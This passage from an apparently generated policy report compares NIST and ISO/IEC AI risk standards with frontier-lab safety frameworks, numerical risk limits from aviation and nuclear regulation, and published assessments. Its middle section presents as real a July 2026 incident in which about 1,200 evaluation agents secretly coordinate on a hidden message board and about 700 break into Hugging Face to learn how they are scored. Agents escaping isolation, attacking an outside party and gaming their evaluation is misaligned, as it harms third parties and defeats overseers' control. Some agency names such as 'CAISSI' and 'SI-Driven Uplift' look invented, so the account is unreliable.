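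The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. Its appendix on chemical and biological misuse describes who might misuse a model and how, with scenarios that include designing a novel agent and releasing a transmissible agent that could start a pandemic. Another appendix covers ways of measuring risk, from multiple-choice questions to laboratory studies of "uplift", which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. The Institute suggests that developers consider leaving a margin of safety between the risk they estimate for a deployment and the risk they anticipate in the real world, with a larger margin for severe or uncertain risks.

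The guidelines apply only to marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with what is already available. The Institute recommends a baseline that includes existing models and other tools. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally helpful one is available elsewhere, but it could mislead over a series of releases. Suppose a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task is 1% with a search engine, and each of ten successive models raises it by two percentage points. Each model adds little risk compared with its predecessor, but the tenth gives the novice a 21% chance.

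Between the two drafts, the Institute changed what it recommended about limits:

| Stage | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identify an unacceptable level of misuse risk and define a threshold for each threat profile | Match the model's expected capabilities to suitable safeguards, considering the organisation's risk tolerances |
| Records of the plan | The thresholds | The criteria for choosing safeguards, and the reasons they are adequate |
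| Theft of the model | Adjust or halt development until the risk is within the organisation's thresholds | Adjust or halt development until the developer has adequately managed the risk |
| Deployment | Deploy only if the developer has adequately managed misuse risk; otherwise consider modifying, delaying or cancelling | If the developer cannot adequately manage the risk, consider modifying or delaying |

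The January draft still uses the idea of tolerance. When a developer deploys a model, it should record why it considers the risks to be within its tolerances. But the Institute no longer recommends that the developer name an unacceptable level for each threat beforehand. This matters because a threshold written before testing is harder to move once the results are in. Larkspur could follow the draft by listing its refusal training and its filter and explaining why it thinks they are adequate, without stating what result would have made it cancel the launch.

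The Institute is similarly reluctant in its table of safeguards. One row is headed "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk", but the advice beside it is that changing the development plan and, if necessary, delaying the model "may be appropriate" if other safeguards are not sufficient.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the January draft, credits comments from more than 70 experts but does not mention thresholds among the key updates. The AI Alliance, an industry group that commented on the July draft, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations but does not say whether the change to thresholds was one of them.

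The drafts also do not fully address loss of control. Their definition of a dual-use foundation model includes models that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", so a model can fall under the guidelines for that reason. But the guidelines concern only deliberate misuse by people, and the January draft explicitly excludes accidental harms to public safety. A developer could therefore follow all seven objectives without examining whether its model could evade human control.

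NIST took comments on the January draft until 15 March 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which prompted the drafts, on 20 January, five days after NIST released the second one.

### NIST's work since 2025

In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". After the September 2026 order on federal terminology, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

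NIST is also revising the framework. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) mentions the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes have little to do with catastrophic risk and would not by themselves affect the instruction to stop. A web guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, found no draft of a new version by April 2026. In late August, NIST's notice still described the revision as in progress, so the 2023 text remained current.

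Several newer projects address catastrophic risk only indirectly. The same guide dates CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative to 17 February 2026 and says it covers the interoperability and security of AI agents. More secure agents might be easier to contain, but securing them does not determine which capabilities are too dangerous to release. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A power grid failure could be catastrophic, but the profile is for infrastructure operators, not frontier model developers. NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile on cybersecurity.

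Other work relates more directly to the most serious risks. In November 2026 CAISSI asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Better measurements of uplift would help a developer find out whether it had reached a capability threshold, if it had set one. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

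The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on control incidents is the most relevant document on loss of control. Its ten practices cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired activity and notifying the government. gHale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guidance especially concerns models that developers have not yet deployed and models with reduced safeguards.

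NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting that had more than 400 participants and covered harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's plans include updating its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

### A real case: the break-in at Hugging Face

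In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The comparison with NIST's framework that follows is this report's analysis, not a finding by METR or NIST.

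Before the evaluation, a conscientious developer following Map 1.1 would have written down its assumption that the agents were isolated and considered who might be harmed if it was wrong. It would have estimated the likelihood and size of that harm under Map 5.1 and, under Measure 3.2, considered how to track a risk with no established metric. This work might well have led to stronger isolation. But Manage 1.1 would have left the developer free to proceed, and the Generative AI Profile encourages tests of offensive cyber capabilities. The danger in July came from the test itself, but NIST treated such tests mainly as a way to find danger.

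Once the attack had begun, the most important subcategory would have been Manage 2.4, which covers deactivating systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use. Breaking into another company is plainly inconsistent with the intended use of agents in an evaluation, so the developer should have been able to deactivate them and should have done so. But somebody would have had to notice the attack first, and the subcategories on monitoring are weaker here. Measure 2.4 concerns systems "in production", and Manage 4.1 concerns monitoring after deployment. Agents under evaluation are neither in production nor deployed, so a developer could follow the wording of both subcategories without monitoring the agents.

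Afterwards, Manage 4.3 would have called for telling those affected, including Hugging Face. The developer would also have returned to Manage 1.1, this time to decide whether to continue developing the model. The instruction to stop would apply if catastrophic risks were present. Hundreds of agents had secretly coordinated an attack on an outside target, which is arguably strong evidence of such a risk. One could also argue that a break-in at a single company is a serious security incident but far from a catastrophe. NIST's framework has no threshold for deciding between these views.

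Manage 2.4 is therefore the only one of these subcategories that comes close to requiring a different decision, and it would have done so only after the agents had strayed from their task. AI 800-1 would not have helped, because no person was deliberately misusing the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The October guidance fits the case much better. The agents' actions match its definition of a control incident, provided that nobody instructed them to attack the platform, and the guidance specifically covers training and evaluation. Under the guidance, the developer should verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume. But the practices are voluntary, so a developer could restart the agents without doing this.

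## Why do the standards set no limit on acceptable risk, and how could one be set?

The ISO/IEC standards and NIST's framework set no limit on acceptable risk largely because they have to suit every organisation that uses AI, and no single limit would. This is a good reason to leave a number out of a general text, but not to let the developer of a frontier model choose one alone, because the people who would die in a catastrophe such as an epidemic have no part in the choice. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used numerical limits for decades. Similar limits might work for AI, although the estimates they would need are still very rough.

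### Risk, capability and compute

A limit on AI can apply to risk, capability or computation, and people often confuse these kinds of limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares all three.

A risk tolerance, also called a risk threshold, combines likelihood and severity. For example, a regulator might decide that no model may add more than a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. This addresses the harm directly and allows a regulator to hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, because the harm from both can be measured in deaths. The difficulty is estimating the likelihood.

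A capability threshold refers to what a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. Frontier safety frameworks mostly rely on these thresholds because developers can test for capabilities before release. But the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies looked mainly at whether a capability could lead to a disaster and less at how likely the disaster was. This can make a threshold too strict or too lax. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others add stronger safeguards.

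A compute threshold is set by the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps) as posing systemic risk, and places extra duties on their providers. A developer can forecast the amount of computation before training begins, when there is no model to test. But it is a crude guide to danger, because models trained with the same amount can differ in ability, and it does not account for safeguards or users. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer examination.

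### The case for leaving the choice to the organisation

The international standards do offer methods for choosing a limit. Ziosi and colleagues describe two from IEC 31010, a standard on techniques for assessing risk. One is to reduce safety risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable. The other is to work out the organisation's "risk bearing capacity", meaning how much risk it can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. Like ISO 31000's definition of risk, this capacity is centred on the organisation, so it is poorly suited to limiting risks to the public, such as epidemics.

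The simplest argument for letting each organisation set its own limit is that one standard has to serve every organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 must suit a firm that sorts job applications, which would have no use for a limit on deaths per year. But a standards body could publish a limit in a separate document that covers only frontier models, much as aviation regulators have separate rules for large passenger aircraft. The developer's size matters even less to outsiders, because a model from a developer with 20 staff could contribute to the same epidemic as a model from one with 5,000, even if the smaller developer may need simpler paperwork.

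A standards committee could also argue that the law should set limits, because the committee is unelected and the standards already expect organisations to meet their legal requirements. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) agree in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. However, if the law contains no limit, a standard that defers to it leaves the decision to the developer. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that explicitly stated a tolerance in terms of probability and severity. Developers set one implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and outsiders can seldom work out what it is.

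The hardest argument to answer is that people disagree about values, including how much to spend to save a life, how much weight future generations deserve and how cautious to be when evidence is limited. Regulators disagree too. According to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. An international committee would struggle to agree on one number from that range.

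But a company left to choose the limit must still make that value judgement, and it has money at stake. An airline passenger has at least chosen to fly and gets a journey in return, whereas someone who dies in an engineered epidemic may never have heard of the developer. Disagreement about how much risk is worth taking is a reason for a public decision, which those at risk can at least influence.

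### What aviation and nuclear limits count

The best-known limit is the "one in a billion" of US aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) equates that phrase with an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. The figure applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning each type of failure that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It is not a limit on crashes, and it excludes accidents unrelated to the aircraft's systems.

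The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and estimated that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such hazards should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million flight-hours. Analysing every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which comes to one per billion flight-hours.

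Campos and colleagues describe the figure as a limit on the frequency of catastrophic accidents, equivalent to one accident in 114,155 years of flying by a single plane. But if an aircraft had 100 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, it would have one accident about every 1,140 years of flying. The FAA states that its values are not goals for the accident rate.

The FAA does not rely on the number alone. It also requires that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculation that a failure is improbable if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A comparable rule for AI might forbid developers to rely on a single safeguard, such as a filter, to keep a user from obtaining a weapon.

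The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two levels instead of one. Under its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (July 2026), a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Between the two, the risk is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. In practice, the operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

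These figures are one person's annual chance of dying. If 10,000 people near a power station each faced a risk at the upper level, about one would die in an average year. The upper level for workers is 1 in 1,000, ten times the level for members of the public.

ONR has a separate measure for large accidents, which is a better model for catastrophic AI risk. It is the annual chance that accidents at a site will kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. The upper level is 1 in 100,000 and the lower level is 1 in 10 million.

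Public inquiries did much to shape the British figures. A recommendation from the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station led to the Health and Safety Executive's original guidelines on tolerable risk (HSE, 1988). According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), the figure for large accidents draws on the 1990 report on another station, Hinkley Point C. The government has told the UK Parliament that an independent panel will review the framework, and ONR (2026) intends to update its own version once it has the findings. Public decisions about risk are therefore possible, but they can take years and need revision.

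The levels also have no legal status. The legal duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An existing site above the upper level may keep operating if its operator shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term; otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting it down. An operator below the lower level must still make any improvement that is reasonably practicable. ONR is renaming the lower level a "regulatory focus level" to make clear that it guides inspectors' attention and is not a target for operators. An AI limit would need a similar duty alongside it, or developers might treat the limit as permission to impose that much risk.

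### From a risk tolerance to a capability threshold

None of these figures would transfer directly to AI. The FAA sets limits per flight-hour and ONR sets them per site, but people all over the world can use the same AI model at once. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world. They consider measuring risk over 12 months, which would suit the business cycle, but note that this could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

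Someone also has to decide which dangers a single limit covers. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the earlier total of 90 in a million. AI developers tend to judge their risks one at a time, and Ziosi and colleagues found that rules for combining them were often missing or implicit. A developer that accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster from each of five dangers accepts a total chance of about 1 in 2,000.

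Koessler and colleagues think that risk tolerances are the better limit in principle but that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release. They therefore recommend using a tolerance mainly to choose capability thresholds, which would work like this:

1. A regulator, or failing that the company, sets the tolerance.
2. Researchers build a risk model, which maps the steps from a model's ability to the eventual harm. For a biological attack, the steps might include getting the materials, growing the pathogen and releasing it.
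3. They use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. That level becomes the capability threshold. The developer tests for it and applies the safeguards when a model reaches it.

US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use overall safety goals to judge whether power stations need new requirements.

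An important advantage of this approach is that someone has to choose the tolerance before the results are in. Larkspur, the fictional developer, could replace its strict release rule with a lenient scoring table after a worrying trial, but it could not change a tolerance set by a regulator. The approach also gives different capability thresholds a common basis. Without one, a company might unknowingly accept far more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Because a tolerance does not prescribe safeguards, developers could look for cheaper or better ones, although the regulator would need considerable expertise to check their work.

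Developers would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require developers to involve outside assessors. Separate assessors could each estimate one stage of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to manipulate the overall estimate. Koessler and colleagues also want the tolerance to inform decisions without dictating them. A company whose estimate exceeded the tolerance might have to notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have the power to veto the release.

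Later work has made the proposal more practical. Campos and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, add indicators for safeguards as well as capabilities. They also suggest that where severity is hard to quantify, a developer could describe a scenario in words and put a number only on its likelihood. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. As an actual limit, this would be far laxer than the standards in aviation or nuclear power. UC Berkeley's risk-management profile recommends its own thresholds for intolerable risk.

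Researchers have also made progress on risk models. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues that breaks a representative attack into steps, estimates each step for an attacker without AI, uses test results to judge how much an AI model would help, and combines the estimates. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. Ziosi and colleagues still consider such modelling immature compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

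### A worked example

Suppose that a regulator sets a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 extra mass-casualty attacks a year for each new AI model. Ten groups a year attempt such an attack, and without the model each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. With the model's help, the chance rises to 0.5%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Without the model, the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.1%, or 0.01 a year (one a century). With the model, it is 10 × 0.5%, or 0.05 a year (one every 20 years). The model therefore adds 0.04 expected attacks a year, which is 400 times the tolerance.

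The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Each row of the table changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were:

| Change | Extra expected attacks a year | Multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 400 |
| 1 attempt a year instead of 10 | 0.004 | 40 |
| 100 attempts a year | 0.4 | 4,000 |
| Success without the model is 0.4% | 0.01 | 100 |
| Success with the model is 0.11% | 0.001 | 10 |
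| Success with the model is 2% | 0.19 | 1,900 |
| The model also encourages 10 more attempts | 0.09 | 900 |
| Tolerance of 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 | 40 |
| Tolerance of 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 4,000 |

If several inputs are wrong at once, the range is much wider. With one attempt a year and a success rate of 0.11%, the model exactly meets the original tolerance. With 100 attempts and a success rate of 2%, it exceeds the tolerance 19,000 times over.

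On the original figures, safeguards would need to remove 99.75% of the added risk to meet the tolerance. A filter that stopped nine out of ten attackers from getting any help would still leave the added risk at 40 times the tolerance.

The example also shows why Koessler and colleagues don't want developers to rely on risk estimates alone. With ten attempts a year, the tolerance allows the success rate to rise only from 0.1% to 0.101%. A trial would need more than 100 million volunteers in each group to detect that difference reliably. But a developer can find out with a few dozen or a few hundred volunteers whether a model gives novices substantial help with a difficult step. If the risk model puts the risk from such help far above the tolerance, the developer can use substantial help as the capability threshold.

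### Uncertain likelihoods and false precision

Critics can reasonably object that nobody knows any of these inputs, which Koessler and colleagues treat as the main argument against risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, and experts have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might want to misuse them.

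A rough estimate can be enough. Every row in the table exceeds the tolerance at least tenfold, so a regulator could conclude that the risk is too high without knowing which row is correct. History also rules out some combinations of values. If 100 groups a year each had a 2% chance of success without AI, there would be two mass-casualty attacks a year on average, and there are not. History is much less useful for estimating how much a new model would raise that chance.

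A regulator can also set requirements without a probability when nobody can estimate one. For some emergency equipment in aircraft cabins, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests, because evacuations vary too much for it to define suitable scenarios for a calculation. Similarly, ONR's draft allows inspectors to concentrate on the hazard when it is high or when knowledge of the risk is uncertain. A capability threshold is a similar approach for AI, because it requires safeguards against a dangerous ability even if there is no agreement on how many people would misuse it.

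This reply matters most for loss of control. The worked example started from a number of attempts and a success rate, but there is no comparable record of models trying to escape their operators' control and causing a catastrophe, so an estimate would rest almost entirely on expert judgement. For now, limits on loss of control will probably have to refer to abilities and safeguards, with the risk tolerance as a rough guide to how strict the limits should be.

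A related objection is that numbers create false precision. A board that reads that the estimated risk is 0.00009 a year, against a limit of 0.0001, may feel reassured even though the true figure could be a hundred times higher. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide such uncertainty, especially when people use it to compare very different risks.

Nuclear and aviation regulators also face this problem. The 2014 edition of ONR's principles tells inspectors to treat the targets as "approximate guidelines" and to take a pessimistic view when a site only just meets one. It adds that moving an estimate slightly to cross the line "does not make an unsafe situation safe". The FAA accepts a calculated result up to three times its one-in-a-billion figure as "on the order of" that figure, and it uses numbers to supplement engineering judgement. An AI developer could report a range and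 compare the pessimistic end with the tolerance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for uncertainty, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often omit one.

Rating risks in words does not solve the problem either, because a manager who calls the risk of an epidemic "low" may mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and nobody can check the judgement without knowing which.

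### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The worked example counts marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right measure for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, since a developer is not responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. For a new danger, such as a model that escapes human control, the whole risk counts.

The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. If a rival already sells a model that raises the success rate to 0.5%, a second model of equal ability adds no risk compared with the first and passes, even though attacks are now five times as likely to succeed as they were before either model existed.

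Even if every release meets the tolerance, small increases can add up over a series of models, as in the earlier example of a novice whose chance of success rose from 1% to 21%. Alaga and Chen, whose work Ziosi and colleagues summarise, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Competition makes it worse, because if developers may also count the models they expect their rivals to release, each can justify a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless.

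An obvious remedy is to fix the baseline, for example at the risk in a year before capable models were available. The risk from every release would then count towards the same total. An established principle in European transport regulation is stricter, and requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. That suits railways, where a new train usually replaces an old one, but a new AI model often adds to those already in use, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

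A developer could object that a fixed baseline is unfair when a rival's equally capable model is already on sale, but so could every developer after the first. The solution is to limit the total risk from all models and divide it among them, as the British regulators did when they divided 1 in 10 million among 100 failure conditions. With a total of 1 in 10,000 a year and 20 frontier models in use, each model's share would be 1 in 200,000 a year. A regulator would have to set and enforce the shares, because a developer does not know how much risk its rivals' models add and cannot hold them to their shares.

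## What have the published assessments found?

Researchers who have compared the general standards with frontier AI practice mostly agree that the standards set out a sound procedure for managing risk but omit much of what is particular to frontier models. They find that developers' own frontier safety frameworks, by contrast, identify the dangers but explain little of the reasoning behind their thresholds. The researchers based these conclusions on the documents and did not study how companies use them. There is least evidence on ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for which developers hold certificates.

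### The Oxford memo

The most detailed comparison is *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an October 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Ziosi and colleagues compared the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and ISO 14971, which covers medical device risks. They chose these five frameworks for being among the most established, not because they thought them the best. For each stage of risk management, they noted what the frameworks and the standards lacked.

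The standards are stricter than the companies' frameworks about responsibility within a company. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management accountable for managing risk, give oversight bodies the separate job of supervising it, and stress that the company must supply enough resources. The frameworks usually assign responsibility to a person or group, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but most are vague about resources or leave them out. However, some frameworks provide for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. OpenAI's framework also provides for outsiders to test its models and safeguards, which the standards rarely include.

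The next stage is setting risk criteria. ISO/IEC 23894 advises a company to decide how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, how to keep its measurements consistent, and how to treat combinations of risks. The frameworks do little of this before setting capability thresholds, and they usually don't explain why a threshold lies where it does. Anthropic explains more than most, since it modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Even so, Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the tiers for different dangers represent the same amount of risk.

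The documents differ most in how they identify risks. The standards describe how to look for risks without listing any, whereas the frameworks mostly start from a fixed list, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Either approach can miss risks if used alone, because a team following a procedure may never think of an engineered pathogen, and one working from a list may stop looking once it reaches the end. The criteria for listing a risk can also be restrictive. OpenAI covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Read literally, this would exclude dangers that nobody can yet measure, which may include some kinds of loss of control. ISO 31000 directs its users to consider the limits of their knowledge, which the frameworks rarely discuss.

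The frameworks are more practical about testing. Microsoft first looks for leading indicators of a dangerous capability and tests in more depth only if it finds them, and Anthropic also starts with a shorter assessment. Such early-warning triggers let a developer concentrate on the most worrying models, but general standards rarely include them. Google gives its models extra software during tests so that the results better reflect what customers might build.

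The frameworks do little to turn test results into estimates of risk. Suppose that novices complete 60% of a difficult protocol with a model from Larkspur, the fictional developer, and 20% without it. A framework would typically have Larkspur compare that result with a capability threshold. The standards would also require Larkspur to estimate how much more likely an attack had become and how many people it might kill. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after working out how the differences could create new hazards. Meta and Anthropic also compare new models with earlier ones, but Ziosi and colleagues found no clear account of whether the companies examine the differences as carefully.

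Under Meta's framework, a model's risk level determines whether Meta stops development, withholds the model, or releases it. The options in ISO 31000 are looser and include taking no further action. Guide 51 calls for evaluating risk both before and after adding safeguards, which only some company frameworks do. The company frameworks also describe safeguards that ISO/IEC 23894 hardly covers, such as misuse filters and staged release, but they rarely explain how the company will implement them. OpenAI's framework is a rare exception, with a plan for choosing safeguards and judging whether they are sufficient.

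Standards also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC reviews its own every three to twelve. Company frameworks can change faster. The memo examined version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, but by February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, already listed version 3.0, which covers misaligned models as well as misuse. The same flexibility would also let a company loosen its framework within months.

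Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches in future standards. Their criticisms of the companies cover only published material, and they acknowledge several times that a developer may do more internally.

### The gap in the evidence on ISO/IEC 42001

The memo by Ziosi and colleagues does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail, because risk management is only one part of what a management system standard covers. It also does not compare NIST's framework with the company frameworks. These limits kept the memo focused, but its findings may not all apply to these two documents. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on letting staff report concerns, so the contrast with company frameworks on reporting would have been smaller if the memo had included it.

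Other assessments cover ISO/IEC 42001 more directly, but only briefly. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares the standard with NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act. It concludes that the standard governs an organisation's processes, not whether a particular system may go on the market, and that the definition of unacceptable risk must come from context, contracts or the law. This agrees with the wording of clause 6.

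*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, reports that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 23894 mentions hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. The closest provision is a control in ISO/IEC 42001 under which organisations define their own measures for verifying and validating a system.

If ISO/IEC 42001 does not name even the best-known fault of chatbots, its drafters probably avoided naming the faults of particular technologies in general. The omission of biological weapons is therefore poor evidence that they considered catastrophes and dismissed them.

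### Open problems and narrow systems

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which shares several authors with the memo, has a broader scope. Ziosi and colleagues posted it in February 2026 and another version in April. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and listed unsettled questions. They claim in a single sentence of the introduction that ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow systems, but they don't argue this clause by clause. Their support for the claim is the set of problems they describe later, many of which arise when someone applies an ordinary step of risk management to a general-purpose model.

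Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems into three types:

- **Lack of consensus.** Experts have not agreed on an answer. An example is how to give outside assessors deep access to a model without exposing the developer's secrets.
- **Conflict with established risk management.** The usual method does not fit frontier AI, or frontier AI practice departs from it. One case is deciding where a system begins and ends when other companies reuse its parts.
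- **Poor implementation.** People broadly agree on what to do but do not do it well. Monitoring of models after release, for instance, remains largely voluntary and patchy.

The types of problem are spread unevenly across the stages. Of the ten problems in planning, which covers scope, objectives and criteria, the paper attributes five to conflicts with established methods, five to poor implementation and none to a lack of consensus. Of the eleven in risk analysis, where developers test models and estimate harm, it attributes five to a lack of consensus. This sorting is a matter of judgement, but it suggests that immature science excuses rough risk estimates more than it excuses a standard's limited advice on scope or criteria, which a committee could improve now.

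The clearest example of a planning problem is specifying an "intended use". Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) explain in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that an assessor can check a system intended to give medical advice on a few conditions, but the same system would have to meet different requirements if someone used it to run job interviews. Without a particular use to examine, developers fall back on generic risks, which are hard to turn into checks an auditor can verify.

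The difficulty is smaller for catastrophic misuse, because a developer can start from the harm. Larkspur can find out whether its model helps novices make a pathogen without foreseeing every use of the model. Risk managers already have methods that start from the harm, such as the fishbone diagram, in which a team writes down a bad outcome and works backwards to its possible causes. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier research that found the method useful for frontier AI, though ill-suited to causes that interact in complicated ways, such as competition between developers.

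The question of boundaries applies more directly to ISO/IEC 42001, under which each organisation determines its role, for example as a producer or provider of AI. Microsoft and Google are both, and customers who retrain a model may become something like producers. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list who depends on whom. Suppose a pharmaceutical company retrains Larkspur's model for drug discovery and weakens its refusals. Larkspur's risk assessment might cover only the product it sold, while the customer might assume that Larkspur had dealt with dangerous chemistry. Both companies could then follow their own procedures without either assessing the retrained model for weapons risks.

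ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to consider how well their controls work and how they might fail. Engineers in older industries know this from long experience, but many AI safeguards are new. In one public competition, participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A developer that followed the standard's advice honestly would have to record great uncertainty about how well its own refusals and filters work.

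The older standards sometimes offer good advice on frontier risks. Guide 51, written in 2014 for products in general, ranks inherently safe design first among safety measures, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. For a language model, the closest equivalent of inherently safe design is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that this can keep a model from acquiring complex scientific knowledge, although it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise cites research in which filtering kept models from learning about biological threats. Guide 51's order of priority therefore seems to suit one of the gravest dangers.

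Outside checks are less developed. IEC 31010, the standard on assessment techniques, calls for independent review of a risk analysis but gives little guidance on how to ensure independence. In many early AI audits that companies described as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results.

The list of problems is illustrative, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a stage with few entries may be one that researchers understand poorly. They propose no solutions, and they leave out communication, monitoring, review and record-keeping to keep the paper manageable. Those are among the activities that ISO/IEC 42001 covers most thoroughly, so the paper gives little idea of how useful the standard is in those areas.

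### Other assessments

Pouget and Zuhdi wrote their article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in March 2024, when European committees were starting to draft standards for the AI Act. They compared AI standards with those for products such as medical devices and machinery. They found that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's framework require users to document consequences and set criteria for acceptable risk, but give no "meaningful guidance" on how to do so. They were mainly concerned at that point with risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The criticism applies equally to catastrophic risk, but they did not test it on a case such as biological misuse.

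Pouget and Zuhdi give an example of a standard far more precise than those for AI. For medical tests that diagnose HIV or Covid-19, a European specification sets the number of experiments, who should administer the test, what to record and the score needed to pass. Pouget and Zuhdi also cite a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which rated eight promising AI standards as middling or poor for maturity and level of detail.

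They also offer a fairly sympathetic explanation of why drafters tend to write about governance, transparency and human control rather than technical checks. Engineers can break conventional software into parts and check each one, but nobody can do this reliably with a large machine learning system, so drafters cannot always specify a technical check.

Two other papers criticise NIST's framework. One of them, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), says the framework "does not focus on the safety and security of frontier AI models" and needs a specialised companion. That criticism is fair to the 2023 framework but less fair to NIST's later work, since the Generative AI Profile covers weapons and the AI 800-1 drafts deal with misuse at length.

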